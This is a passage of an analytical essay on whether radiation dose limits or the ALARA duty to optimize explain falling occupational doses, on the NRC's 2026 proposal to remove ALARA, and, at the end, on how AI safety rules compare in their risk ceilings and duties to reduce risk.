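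The German figures come from a national register of almost 380,000 people. BfS does not specify whether the average includes aircrew or people with no measurable dose. At the US Department of Energy, including people with no measurable dose cuts the average to a fifth. Germany also lowered its worker limit from 50 to 20 mSv in 2001. The number of people above 20 mSv fell from 33 in 2000 to 3 in 2010, which the lower limit could explain as well as optimization could.

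A better argument for optimization than the German trend is that a duty to optimize gives plants a legal reason to reduce doses already below the limit. Under a dose limit alone, a plant whose welders receive 1 rem would have no legal reason to bring them down to 0.5. The duty applies to every job, every year, so planners look for whatever works, such as valves with less cobalt, cleaner water or rehearsals. On this view, better technology isn't a rival explanation, because plants bought it to reduce doses.

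EDF's records from Dampierre support part of this argument, but the company had set up its ALARA committees before French regulators required them. We therefore need separate evidence on whether people reduced doses deliberately and on whether the law made them do it.

### American reactors since 1973

In 1973, American reactors averaged 582 person-rem each. That rose to 790 in 1980 and was still 753 in 1983, according to the NRC's report for 2000. The average then fell in most years, reaching 53 in 2024.

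| Year | Person-rem per reactor | Workers per reactor with a measurable dose | Average measurable dose | People above 2 rem | People above 5 rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 571 | 744 | 0.77 rem | 5,160 | 351 |
| 1980 | 790 | 1,183 | 0.67 rem | 7,645 | 391 |
| 1984 | 708 | 1,260 | 0.56 rem | 7,891 | 74 |
| 1990 | 333 | 988 | 0.34 rem | 2,149 | 0 |
| 1994 | 203 | 780 | 0.26 rem | 548 | 0 |
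| 2004 | 100 | 672 | 0.15 rem | 201 | 0 |
| 2024 | 53 | 560 | 0.09 rem | 17 | 0 |

The last two columns count each person once. The columns for workers and average dose count people again at each plant where they worked.

The NRC rewrote its radiation rules in 1991, and companies had to comply by January 1994. The old rules said companies should make every reasonable effort to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and the new ones required it. But the average dose per reactor had already fallen to 244 person-rem by 1993, so nearly three-quarters of the fall since 1983 came before the requirement took effect. Doses per reactor fell by about 11% a year between 1983 and 1993, and by about 4% a year from 1994 to 2024.

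This timing is evidence against a large, sudden effect of the 1994 rule, but weaker evidence against a gradual one. Plants probably made the cheapest reductions first, so later progress would have slowed under any rule, and companies knew for years that the requirement was coming. The NRC warns that collective doses from before 1994 may be about 10% too high because some were estimated from dose ranges, but doses fell far more than that, so changes in record-keeping don't explain the decline.

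Some of the fall was a return from an unusual peak. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plants had to make safety modifications, and crews did much of the work in radioactive areas. The NRC lists the completion of this work among the reasons doses fell, along with continued efforts to reduce exposure. From 1973 to 1978 the average was about 507 person-rem per reactor. If that was the normal level, returning to it accounts for roughly a third of the drop from 753 to 53. The rest of the drop, from 507 to 53, is a 90% reduction.

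The decade before 1983 also shows why a falling average dose can mislead. Between 1973 and 1983, the average measurable dose fell from 0.94 to 0.66 rem, but the collective dose per reactor rose by 29% because the number of workers with a measurable dose nearly doubled, from 616 to 1,143 per reactor. Since 1983, the number of exposed workers per reactor has halved, and the average dose has fallen to about a seventh of what it was.

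Doses were also well below 5 rem before most of this happened. The NRC found an average measurable dose of 0.40 rem in 1979 across all its license holders, including hospitals and factories. That was 8% of 5 rem, fifteen years before ALARA became a requirement.

### Outages, equipment and the amount of work

Crews receive most of their dose while a reactor is shut down for refueling and repairs, so doses depend heavily on the outage schedule. River Bend in Louisiana had 148.5 outage days in 2023 and a collective dose of 293 person-rem. In 2024 it had no outage, and its dose was 27 person-rem. Perry in Ohio went from 425 person-rem to 37 as its outage days fell from 63 to 10. Because these drops came with far fewer outage days, they aren't evidence that optimization improved.

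Reactors now spend much less time shut down than they did in the 1980s. In 1983 they produced 59% of the electricity they could have, and in 2024 they produced 93%. The share they failed to produce fell from 41% to 7%, a factor of about six, while the dose per reactor fell by a factor of fourteen. If dose were proportional to lost production, less downtime would explain a large part of the long-run fall. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, a report by the industry's trade group, NEI, charts both outage length and dose per worker. Owners would want shorter outages even if radiation were harmless, because they lose sales while a reactor is shut down.

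Downtime does not explain the fall in dose over the last two decades, however. Reactors ran at 93% of capacity in both 2004 and 2024, yet the dose per reactor fell by 47%. It fell from 156 to 95 person-rem at boiling-water reactors and from 71 to 32 at pressurized-water reactors, so the drop did not come from a change in the mix of the two types. The 5 rem limit and the ALARA requirement did not change. Lost production only roughly tracks the hours crews spend in radioactive areas, but plants must also have done something to lower the dose from the work itself.

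Equipment and water chemistry are good candidates for what brought doses down. In 1984, fifty specialists from ten countries met at Brookhaven National Laboratory to compare doses at their plants. *Summary of Comparative Assessment of U.S. and Foreign Nuclear Power Plant Dose* (Baum and Horan, 1985) ranks fifteen factors behind the differences by estimated importance. Plant chemistry came first, followed by water purification and the choice of materials low in cobalt and nickel. Worker motivation came seventh and management's commitment to dose control ninth, and the dose limit was not on the list. The specialists broadly agreed that complying with limits was relatively easy and that ALARA was hard to put into practice.

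The ranking is expert judgment, and some of the factors serve more than one purpose. Good water chemistry also prevents corrosion that can stop a plant from selling electricity. Older American pressurized-water reactors had averaged 904 defects in their steam generator tubes by 1980, while the three plants with the lowest doses had 29 between them. Owners would want to prevent these defects for commercial reasons. But Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania had no tube defects, yet its dose was 1.0 person-rem per megawatt-year of electricity, close to the American average of 1.2.

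Low-cobalt steel is clearer evidence that designers were trying to reduce doses, since it has little commercial use beyond reducing radiation. The Swedish company ASEA-Atom specified steel with no more than about 0.05% cobalt for parts in contact with water flowing toward the core, and it purified the water thoroughly. Its later designs succeeded in reducing doses. The company's first large Swedish boiling-water reactor in the comparison, from 1975, had a collective dose of about 0.8 person-rem per megawatt-year, while two from around 1981 had only 0.06.

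The nuclear industry combines both explanations. *Nuclear Industry Experiences in Occupational Exposure*, a World Nuclear Association poster by Lips, Coates and colleagues, presents low doses as a success for optimization. It also reports that changes in water chemistry reduced dose rates by as much as a factor of ten. Those changes are an example of optimization if plants made them to reduce dose, but not if plants made them to protect their pipes and the lower dose was a side effect. Dose records can't show why plants made the changes, but purchasing records and planning documents from the time might.

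Doses also depend on how much radioactive work is done. The *2024 Summary* from the Department of Energy (DOE) reports that the department's collective dose has fallen by 89% since 1986, and that the fall coincided with the end of Cold War weapons production. DOE requires ALARA programs at all its sites but says in its ten-year review that it can't measure their overall effect, because closures, lower production and cleanup work changed doses at the same time.

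An economic stimulus law that Congress passed in 2009 came close to an experiment. It put more than $5 billion into cleaning up DOE sites and created almost 8,000 jobs there. Collective dose reached 600 person-rem in 2010, 66% above the ten-year average, and fell again as the money ran out, though neither the dose limit nor the ALARA duty had changed. DOE attributes the rise directly to the additional work and workers.

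Wages and liability are harder to test as causes. Expensive labor would lead a plant to buy more protection, but through the same comparison of costs and benefits that optimization requires. The 1995 Three Mile Island ruling prevented neighbors from using ALARA to show a breach of duty, yet reactor doses fell from 198 person-rem in 1995 to 122 in 2000. Fear of lawsuits over ALARA was therefore probably not the main cause, although the ruling did not cover workers.

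### Countries with a lower limit

Comparing American and foreign reactors doesn't suggest that the level of the limit matters a great deal. The NRC kept its limit at 50 mSv after ICRP lowered its recommended limit to 20, and most of the foreign reactors are in countries that have adopted the lower limit. In 2024, American pressurized-water reactors did better than foreign ones, averaging 32 person-rem against 50, but American boiling-water reactors did worse, averaging 95 against 20.

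Both foreign averages are too low for a fair comparison because they include many idle reactors. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and Germany shut down some, so the American advantage in pressurized-water reactors is probably larger than it looks. Japan supplies 30% of the foreign data on boiling-water reactors, but even if its reactors contributed no dose, the other foreign reactors would average about 29 person-rem, less than a third of the American figure.

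But American boiling-water reactors had higher doses than Swedish and Finnish ones even before the limits differed. Baum and Horan report that between 1978 and 1982, when ICRP still recommended a limit of 50 mSv, American boiling-water reactors had 2.1 person-rem per megawatt-year, Swedish ones 0.32 and Finnish ones 0.08. The American figure for 2024 was 0.10, close to what Finland had achieved more than forty years earlier under the older recommendation.

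In the same period, American pressurized-water reactors had a collective dose of 1.2 person-rem per megawatt-year, the highest of the countries compared. French reactors had about 0.26. The American figure is now 0.03, so a large improvement did not require a lower legal limit.

Collective dose is a poor test of a limit on individuals, so the highest individual doses matter too. In 1995, 730 American reactor workers received more than 2 rem, compared with 17 of the more than 81,000 monitored in 2024. Reactors have nearly met the limit ICRP recommends, an average of 2 rem a year, without any law requiring it.

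ICRP's recommendation might still have influenced American managers. If they expected the NRC to adopt the lower limit, they would have worked hardest on reducing doses above 2 rem. From 1990 to 1993, the number of people above that level fell by 67% while collective dose fell by 28%. But the declines were almost the same from 1983 to 1987, before the recommendation, at 68% and 28%. These figures show no obvious effect of the recommendation, though they don't rule one out, because the earlier period may have had its own pressures to reduce high doses.

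A deeper problem with comparing countries is that their nuclear plants learn from one another. They share dose data and methods through ISOE, equipment makers sell to many countries, and specialist workers cross borders. Suppose a French plant develops a remote welding tool because its welders are close to the 20 mSv limit, and an American plant then buys the tool to shorten an outage. The French limit would have reduced American doses. The US record shows that a country can reach low doses without adopting 20 mSv itself, but not what would have happened if no country had adopted it.

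The reactor data are also weak evidence about industrial radiography, where a lower limit would affect more people. American radiographers averaged 0.62 rem in 2014 and 0.50 rem in 2024, with a low of 0.40 rem in 2021 and no steady trend. Their doses could be higher than reactor workers' because protection costs more, enforcement is weaker, or their employers lack a reactor owner's commercial reasons to reduce dose. A useful test would compare similar pipeline crews in the United States and in a country with a 20 mSv limit.

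### Patients, who have no limit

Medicine offers a test of whether doses can fall without a limit. Chen, in *UNSCEAR's new evaluations on medical and occupational exposure to ionizing radiation*, compares the committee's worldwide estimates from its 2008 and 2020/2021 assessments. Dividing collective dose by the number of examinations gives the average dose for each type:

| Type of examination | Number, 2008 assessment | Number, 2020/2021 assessment | Dose each, 2008 assessment | Dose each, 2020/2021 assessment |
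|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X-rays, excluding dental | 2,900 million | 2,630 million | 0.81 mSv | 0.36 mSv |
| CT scans | 220 million | 400 million | 7.0 mSv | 6.4 mSv |
| Interventional procedures | 3.6 million | 24 million | 11 mSv | 14 mSv |
| Nuclear medicine scans | 33 million | 40 million | 6.1 mSv | 7.5 mSv |
| All, including dental | 3,660 million | 4,190 million | 1.2 mSv | 1.0 mSv |

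The dose from an ordinary X-ray more than halved, although no law capped what a patient could receive. Doses can therefore fall without a limit. The table can't show that optimization caused the drop, because hospitals also replaced their equipment and UNSCEAR changed how it estimated doses. The apparent improvement in CT is well within the uncertainty, which is 45% for collective dose in the later assessment.

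Patients worldwide received about the same total dose in both assessments, roughly 4.2 million person-sieverts a year, because the number of CT scans, which deliver far more radiation than ordinary X-rays, nearly doubled. Optimization can make each scan less harmful, but the number of scans doctors order depends on justification and on what medicine can do with the images. A country's medical dose could therefore rise even if every scan were well optimized.

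Diagnostic reference levels, the survey-based benchmarks for each procedure, should allow a sharper test. Hospitals whose typical dose is just above the level have to review their practice, while those just below, which probably have similar scanners and patients, do not. If doses then fell faster at the hospitals just above the level, the review would be the likely cause. A before-and-after comparison of the hospitals with the highest doses would be less convincing, because some will have had unusually high readings by chance in the first survey, and these will tend to fall in the next one whether or not anybody acts.

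Doses to medical staff, unlike doses to their patients, are subject to a limit as well as a duty to optimize. The worldwide average for staff was 0.6 mSv a year in the early 1980s and 0.5 mSv in 2010 to 2014. This small drop is an uncertain measure of progress, because the number of monitored workers rose from about 1.9 million to 9 million and the later average could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.0 mSv. There may also have been little left to reduce at a reasonable cost, since doses were already so low.

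### Aircrew, whose exposure is hard to reduce

Aircrew averaged 2.7 mSv a year from 2010 to 2014, more than five times the average for workers exposed to human-made sources. The radiation comes from space, and an aircraft can't carry enough shielding to stop it. Airlines can lower crew doses by flying lower, changing routes or giving crew fewer hours.

These options are usually poor value. Suppose that flying lower on a long route would save each of twelve crew members 0.01 mSv. The total is 0.012 person-rem, worth about $62 at the NRC's value, while one extra tonne of fuel costs several hundred dollars. An airline that followed the cost-benefit rule for its crew would not fly lower. Aircrew's relatively high doses therefore fit the theory of optimization well.

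But 2.7 mSv is also only 14% of ICRP's limit for workers. Aircrew are far below the limit mainly because of how strong cosmic radiation is and how many hours they fly. On a route that gives 5 microsieverts an hour, someone who flies 900 hours a year receives 4.5 mSv. Rules that restrict flying hours to prevent fatigue therefore also restrict dose.

Aircrew doses are far below the limit with very little optimization, so the nature of the work could also explain some of the gap between doses and the limit in other jobs. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove that optimization works. A fall in doses over time would be better evidence, but the aircrew record is short because, as UNSCEAR notes, most countries paid little attention to natural sources of radiation at work until the 1990s.

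### What a limit does that optimization does not

The best evidence that a ceiling changes behavior comes from American reactors in the early 1980s. The rules then limited a worker's quarterly dose and running lifetime total, which could average no more than 5 rem a year. Some workers could so legally exceed 5 rem in a single year, and 391 did in 1980. That number fell to 74 in 1984, one in 1985 and zero in 1986.

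Doses above 5 rem fell sharply at reactors from 1980 to 1984, but not because plants reduced radiation generally. Over the same period, the collective dose rose by 3%, the number of people above 2 rem rose slightly, and the number with a measurable dose rose by 21%. That is what we'd expect if managers were taking people off a job as they approached 5 rem and sending in replacements. ICRP had recommended a flat annual limit of 5 rem in 1977, and American plants seem to have adopted one in practice well before the law required it.

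Optimization alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. A plant minimizing the total cost of dose and protection would have little reason to concentrate on 5 rem in particular, and better technology should have lowered doses at every level. The early 1980s are therefore fairly good evidence that an expected or voluntary ceiling affected doses, and also of its weakness, since the total dose did not fall.

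The ceiling nevertheless protected individuals who would have received higher doses if plants had minimized only collective dose. Suppose a plant has eight identical repairs to do in a year. An experienced welder would receive 1 rem from each, and a slower trainee would receive 1.5. Collective dose is lowest if the experienced welder does all eight and receives 8 rem. A 5 rem limit forces the plant to give three of the repairs to a trainee. The collective dose rises from 8 to 9.5 person-rem, which costs an extra $7,800 at the NRC's dollar value per person-rem, but the experienced welder's dose falls by 3 rem.

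With a 2 rem limit, the welder could do only two repairs, and the plant would need six trainees for the rest, which would raise the collective dose to 11 person-rem. Whether that is better depends on how much weight we give to fairness between workers, which collective dose doesn't measure. A large enough charge for high individual doses could produce the same result in the optimization calculation, but the plant would set the charge and could save money by setting it low. A legal limit takes that choice away from the plant.

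Companies can also base the lower levels they use every day on the limit, as Tokyo Electric did with its screening levels. Where they do, some of what looks like optimization is an effect of the limit. But the evidence comes from a handful of companies, and the British investigation level did not change when the limit fell.

### The practice and the legal duty

Good evidence shows that people can reduce doses a great deal when they try. Dampierre's planners and ASEA-Atom's designers both set out to do it, and we know roughly how they did. Reactor doses have also halved since 2004, although neither the limit nor the amount of downtime changed. This suggests continued effort, but we can't tell from it how much of that effort was meant to reduce doses.

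It is much less certain how much of that effort depended on the legal duty. American plants typically write five-year plans for reducing dose, and NEI's *Graded Approach to Long-Term Dose Reduction Plan* advises them to match the work they put into a plan to their current performance. The industry's own goals, the cost of outages and the price of skilled labor would all remain if the duty disappeared. Lips and colleagues praise optimization and would keep it, but they ask regulators to press less for formal assessments where doses are already very low.

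But these programs developed alongside the duty. Regulators asked for ALARA, universities trained specialists to carry it out, and managers came to judge a plant partly by its dose. A company might now reduce doses out of habit or professional pride that it would never have developed without the law. In that case, the 1994 date is a poor test of the duty's effect, because that effect began with the weaker wording of the 1970s and grew slowly.

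To separate these explanations, we would need to compare similar plants with the same limit, only some of which had a duty to optimize. US reactors don't allow this comparison because ALARA applied to every plant. Removing the duty while keeping the limit, as the NRC proposed in 2026, would at least let us compare doses before and after. The industries to watch would be those with the fewest commercial reasons to reduce dose, most obviously radiography.

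## The US proposal to keep the limits and remove ALARA

In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its regulations while leaving the worker limit at 5 rem a year. If doses stay far below the limit because companies have a duty to reduce them, doses should rise once that duty ends. No other event comes as close to a direct test of this, but the test would be imperfect because the proposal would also let some workers exceed 5 rem in a year, and companies could keep their existing ALARA programs.

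### From the 2015 petitions to the 2026 proposal

In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions asking it to stop basing its rules on the LNT model. The petitioners argued that low doses of radiation are good for people, an idea called hormesis. They wanted the agency to drop ALARA, double the worker limit to 10 rem and raise the public limit to the same level, a hundredfold increase. They also wanted to end the lower limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for radiation rules, and noted that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported using it that way.

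President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025, directing the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed numbers that a company either meets or doesn't. The order describes LNT and ALARA as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, and criticizes the requirement that nuclear plants protect people from radiation below natural levels. Its larger aim is to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

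Two months later, Idaho National Laboratory published a report in favor of eliminating ALARA. The laboratory also recommended higher limits for workers and the public, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). One of its reasons for a higher public limit was to make people more accepting of radiation. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, removed ALARA from its own regulations in 2025 without a public rulemaking, as Zhang reports.

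In March 2026, anonymous sources said that the NRC's draft would also drop the LNT model, according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), but the version released on July 1 kept it. The public could comment until August 31, and the agency expected to finish the rule "in the coming months", according to McDermott's Associated Press report, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026). On August 27, Brumfiel's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) still described the change as upcoming. News coverage through the end of August mentions no final rule, and the rule's status since then is unclear.

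### What would replace ALARA

The NRC calls the replacement for ALARA a "graded approach to dose management". Companies would have to add protective measures as doses passed fixed thresholds, so that nobody's dose exceeded the limit.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duty below the limits | ALARA | Graded approach to dose management |
| Worker training | Above 0.1 rem a year | Same |
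| Individual monitoring | Above 0.5 rem a year | Same |
| Worker limit | 5 rem a year | 5 rem, or up to 10 with a planned extension |
| Public limit | 100 millirem a year, or up to 500 with NRC approval | 100 millirem, or more with NRC approval and no fixed maximum |
| Air emissions constraint | 10 millirem a year | 10 or 25, at the company's choice |

The thresholds for training and monitoring already exist. The NRC's examples include nothing new between 0.5 rem and 5 rem, the range that includes most workers with high doses. The NRC was still writing its guidance in July, and that guidance could add steps such as extra planning or shielding.

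The guidance would also give ALARA a stopping point, which it has lacked, by letting a company turn down a measure that costs too much. One acceptable test would be $5,200 per person-rem. In the earlier shielding example, the manager could refuse layer C, which costs $15,000 per person-rem, without worrying about an inspector.

It is less clear whether she would have to buy layers A and B, which cost $2,000 and $4,000 per person-rem. Under the cost-benefit rule she should buy both. But the graded approach is meant to keep people under the limit, and her workers would receive only 0.5 rem each with no shielding. The NRC wants to require reductions only if they are reasonable "and are supportive of compliance with those dose limits". If inspectors took that second condition literally, she could leave out all three layers, and her workers would receive five times the dose they would have received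 under optimization.

The NRC says its approach still counts as optimization under international standards. That would be true if companies had to buy whatever protection passed the cost test. If they only had to show that nobody would exceed the 5 rem limit, protection would depend almost entirely on that limit.

The planned guidance would let a company skip the cost-benefit analysis when it expects no member of the public to receive 25 millirem a year, a quarter of the limit. Suppose a site gives 1,000 neighbors 20 millirem each, and a $10,000 filter would halve that. The filter would prevent 10 person-rem of exposure, worth $52,000 at the NRC's value per person-rem, but the company would not have to consider it.

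The NRC did reject a system based purely on limits, which it calls "go/no-go", because scientists haven't established a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. The 2020 analysis it cites put any threshold at 1 rem or lower, so a worker limit that removed the risk entirely would have to be at most a fifth of today's, which is stricter than the critics of ALARA wanted.

### Planned doses above 5 rem

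The NRC's chairman, Nieh, stresses in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* that the proposal does not change the dose limits, but this is only partly true for workers. Under a "planned occupational dose limit extension", a company could plan for a worker to receive up to 10 rem in a year, as long as the worker's total for that year and the previous four stayed within 25 rem.

Suppose a radiographer has received 2 rem in each of the past four years. The five-year total leaves room for another 17 rem, so only the 10 rem cap restricts her. The five-year total would restrict only workers who had averaged more than 3.75 rem a year over the previous four years. Fewer than 30 commercial workers received even 3 rem in 2024, so the effective ceiling on a planned job would be 10 rem for almost everyone.

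American rules already allow planned doses of up to 10 rem in exceptional circumstances, but a company must first establish the worker's lifetime dose history. The NRC has no record of anyone using this option since it was created in 1991, and suspects the paperwork deters companies. The new extension would require only five years of records. The company would have to approve the dose in writing beforehand and explain the risks to the worker. Minors and women who had declared a pregnancy could not take part.

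The NRC's reason for wanting the extension is evidence that the limit sometimes binds. It reports that maintenance jobs occasionally require doses above the annual limit, and that companies add shielding or bring in more workers to stay within it. The NRC doesn't estimate how many such jobs there are.

The extension also resembles the rules from before 1994, under which hundreds of reactor workers exceeded 5 rem in some years. Reactor doses are now so much lower that this many workers are unlikely to exceed 5 rem again. Radiography firms, which employ most of the people who receive more than 2 rem, have more use for the extension.

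Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of ICRP, told Nuclear News that she objects to letting companies grant extensions without considering lifetime exposure, though a single year above 5 rem doesn't necessarily concern her. The legal maximum dose over a career would hardly change, since workers may already receive 5 rem every year, but the extension would make it easier to approach that maximum. Martinez also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses, in which case their consent would not be fully free.

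### Whether ALARA needed replacing

The NRC objects to ALARA mainly because companies can't tell when they have done enough, too much depends on personal judgment, and inspectors can enforce it unevenly. Some supporters of ALARA agree with part of this. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, approves of the principle but told Nuclear News that people have "consistently misinterpreted" it. He considers the NRC's response to the executive order broadly consistent with current science.

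The complaints are strongest for new reactors. An operating plant can adjust its procedures every year, but a designer has to choose a wall's thickness long before an inspector judges whether it was reasonable. Nieh described these designers as "trying to hit a moving target", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. EDF's experience with Flamanville 3 supports him on the importance of early design decisions.

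There is less evidence that ALARA has held up new reactors. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, complains in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) that the NRC gives no examples, and asks it to identify real delays or redesigns. The pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* reports that new reactors are already getting licenses under the existing framework, and finds no compelling need to change the dose limits. Zhang reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists finds no technical or practical basis for changing the NRC's use of either LNT or ALARA.

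Even if ALARA has been misapplied, the NRC could have kept it and told companies when they could stop reducing doses. The Environmental Protection Network recommends trying this first. The NRC replies that a clarification would not fix the problem permanently. Companies already spend well above the agency's $5,200 figure, so publishing a number isn't enough to limit their spending. But the NRC's replacement, the graded approach, would put the same figure in guidance and let companies justify a different one. Unless the term "ALARA" is itself the problem, it is hard to see why guidance would work for the graded approach but not for ALARA.

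The replacement would still leave a lot to judgment. Martinez favors the new wording but isn't convinced that some of the changes "aren't just a different type of subjectivity". The NRC would also delete a rule that caps radiation in areas open to the public at 2 millirem in any hour. It considers the rule redundant because the annual limit already protects people. But an inspector can check an hourly dose with a meter, as the Environmental Protection Network points out, while an annual dose depends on assumptions about how long people stay in the area.

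### Emissions at 25 millirem

The NRC would let sites choose a constraint of 25 millirem a year in place of the current 10. It would also apply the new figure to reactors, whose design objective for liquid discharges is now 3 millirem. A site above 25 millirem would have to consider corrective action. If no correction was worth its cost, the site could propose a higher constraint below the public limit of 100 millirem.

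The NRC estimates that someone who received 10 millirem every year for 70 years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 2,900. At 25 millirem a year, the risk would be about 1 in 1,100. The agency considers both small next to the one in five chance of dying of cancer anyway. That comparison does little to show that either dose is acceptable, because the risk from almost any single source of pollution looks small beside one in five. The Environmental Protection Network points out that EPA considered 25 millirem for its own standard in 1989 and rejected it as too high.

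The group also asks who would benefit from raising the constraint. If no site would emit more, the change achieves nothing, and if some would, the NRC should name them and count the harm. The NRC relies on EPA's surveys from the 1980s, which found no site above 10 millirem. The operator of a site at 8 millirem might still want more room for a bad year, just as a plant leaves a margin between its workers' planned doses and the limit. The NRC doesn't report how many sites are in that position today.

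Raising the constraint could also bring back the double regulation that ended in 1996 if EPA decided that 25 millirem was too high and again set its own limit for these sites. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why Modernization of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Radiation Protection Framework Requires Coordination* treats rethinking ALARA as legitimate but calls for coordinating it across federal law. Bahadori also sees a drawback for public debate, since very low emissions limits make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants harm their neighbors.

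### What a saving of $9.53 million implies

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry $9.53 million a year, and state regulators and the agency itself another $0.95 million. The Environmental Protection Network calculates that the industry's savings come to about $560 for each of more than 17,000 licenses. That is a small sum for a rule that the NRC blames for "significant economic costs".

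Much of the saving may come from less paperwork. The NRC expects companies to spend about 37,300 fewer hours a year on records and reports. If an hour costs $150, that alone would save $5.6 million a year. Industrial radiography, the industry with the highest doses, accounts for 89% of the hours saved, apparently because the proposal would delete a list of duties for the firms' radiation safety officers.

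The total may be small because ALARA costs little, which would undermine the case for removing it. Or the estimate may leave out the main costs. For example, the NRC did not estimate the savings from cheaper shielding at future reactors because designs vary too much. A third possibility is that companies would keep spending money to reduce doses for their own reasons, such as shorter outages, so removing the rule would save them almost nothing. That would fit the evidence that reactors cut doses before ALARA became a requirement.

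The estimate doesn't show which explanation is right, but at $5,200 per person-rem, only about 2,000 person-rem of extra dose would cancel the combined saving of $10.5 million. That is 30% of the collective dose in the NRC's commercial records for 2024, and a smaller share of the true total, because those records leave out most sites that states regulate. Bahadori told Nuclear News that even a slight rise in doses could wipe out the savings if workers asked for higher pay in return.

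Companies could save a lot of money with little extra dose if they now pay for measures that reduce dose very little for their cost. For example, dropping measures that cost $50,000 per person-rem avoided would save $9.53 million and add only about 190 person-rem. The NRC could have made its case much stronger by listing such measures and their costs.

Instead, the NRC's draft analysis lists "increased worker exposure to ionizing radiation allowed" as a benefit, as the Environmental Protection Network found. The word "allowed" means that the draft is describing what the rule would permit, not predicting that exposure will rise. The draft calls the health effects "of unknown magnitude" but expects them to be minimal. Still, the NRC has kept the linear model, and by its own risk figure, every additional 10,000 person-rem would cause about six cancer deaths. The group is right that an agency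 using this model should count added dose as a cost.

### Which doses would show who was right

Neither side has published a forecast precise enough to test. McDermott reports that Nieh doesn't expect major changes at existing large reactors, and the NRC emphasizes that companies can keep their current programs. The Environmental Protection Network expects exposures to rise but leaves it to the NRC to work out how much.

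The NRC also attributes today's low doses to company efforts that are "generally founded on ALARA practices", and believes that those efforts often go too far. By that reasoning, doses should rise somewhat if the proposal works as intended, so a rise alone would not prove the critics right. If workers received another 500 person-rem and companies saved $20 million, the saving would be $40,000 per person-rem, a good trade by the NRC's standard, but a saving of only $1 million for the same dose would be a bad one. Judging the result will therefore require records of spending as well as dose.

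| Record | Level in 2024 | What a rise would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Average measurable dose, industrial radiographers | 0.50 rem | ALARA was restraining firms with few commercial reasons to reduce dose |
| Collective dose per reactor | 53 person-rem | Goals and outage costs were not enough without the duty |
| Commercial workers above 5 rem | 0 | Companies are using the new extension |
| Average measurable dose, Department of Energy | 0.057 rem | Removing ALARA there had an effect, if the work stayed the same |

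The number of people above 5 rem would help separate the effects of the two changes. The extension directly affects only workers who would otherwise reach the limit, while removing ALARA could raise doses at every level. Doses between 2 and 5 rem would be harder to interpret, because the extension could raise them too if managers who can get one plan for doses closer to the limit.

These comparisons need several years of data because reactor and radiography doses vary from year to year. If a final rule took effect early in 2027, a reasonable test would compare average doses for 2022 to 2024 with those for 2028 to 2030, which leaves companies a year to change their programs. The Department of Energy's records for 2026 will provide an earlier hint, though its doses depend heavily on how much cleanup work it does.

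Firms still subject to ALARA would be a useful comparison group, but the NRC would also require the states that regulate radiography to remove it. Firms in some states would still have the duty while those states rewrote their rules, but many of these states don't send dose records to the NRC. Foreign reactors are a better comparison. If American doses rose while doses in countries that kept optimization continued to fall, the rule change would be a likely cause.

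If doses stayed low, that would suggest companies no longer need the legal duty, though they may have needed it in the past. New reactors would be a better test because they have no existing program to keep. Their designers' dose estimates and shielding plans could show a change years before anyone works at the plants.

Other parts of the proposal could make the records harder to use. The NRC would introduce a reporting threshold for workers' monitoring results, which might remove many low doses from the national data. It would also let companies choose newer methods of calculating dose. One of them gives results about 30% lower for the same gamma or neutron radiation, according to the NRC's draft analysis, as quoted by the Environmental Protection Network. A designer who switched to it could let through about 43% more radiation and report the same dose. The newer method may well be more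 accurate, but analysts would have to recalculate old and new doses by the same method before comparing them.

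## Risk ceilings and duties to reduce risk in AI rules

Most rules for advanced AI have no equivalent of ALARA. Some set a ceiling beyond which a company should not proceed. Others only require companies to publish their safety plans and report what goes wrong. Among the main European and American rules, only the EU AI Act's article on high-risk systems combines a ceiling with a duty to reduce risk, and that article isn't aimed at the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents.

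| Rule | Ceiling on risk | Duty to reduce further | Who first decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | Yes, without a number | Yes, as far as technically feasible | The company |
| EU code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | Yes, without a number | No | The company |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | The company |
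| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, 2025 versions | Partly, based on what a model can do | No | The company |

The last column is a large difference from radiation law, where the regulator sets one limit for every plant.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A radiation limit caps dose, which regulators can convert into a risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert. AI has no such conversion rate, so what a ceiling measures matters a great deal.

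*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold specifies how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold specifies an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, and calls for extra safeguards once a model has it.

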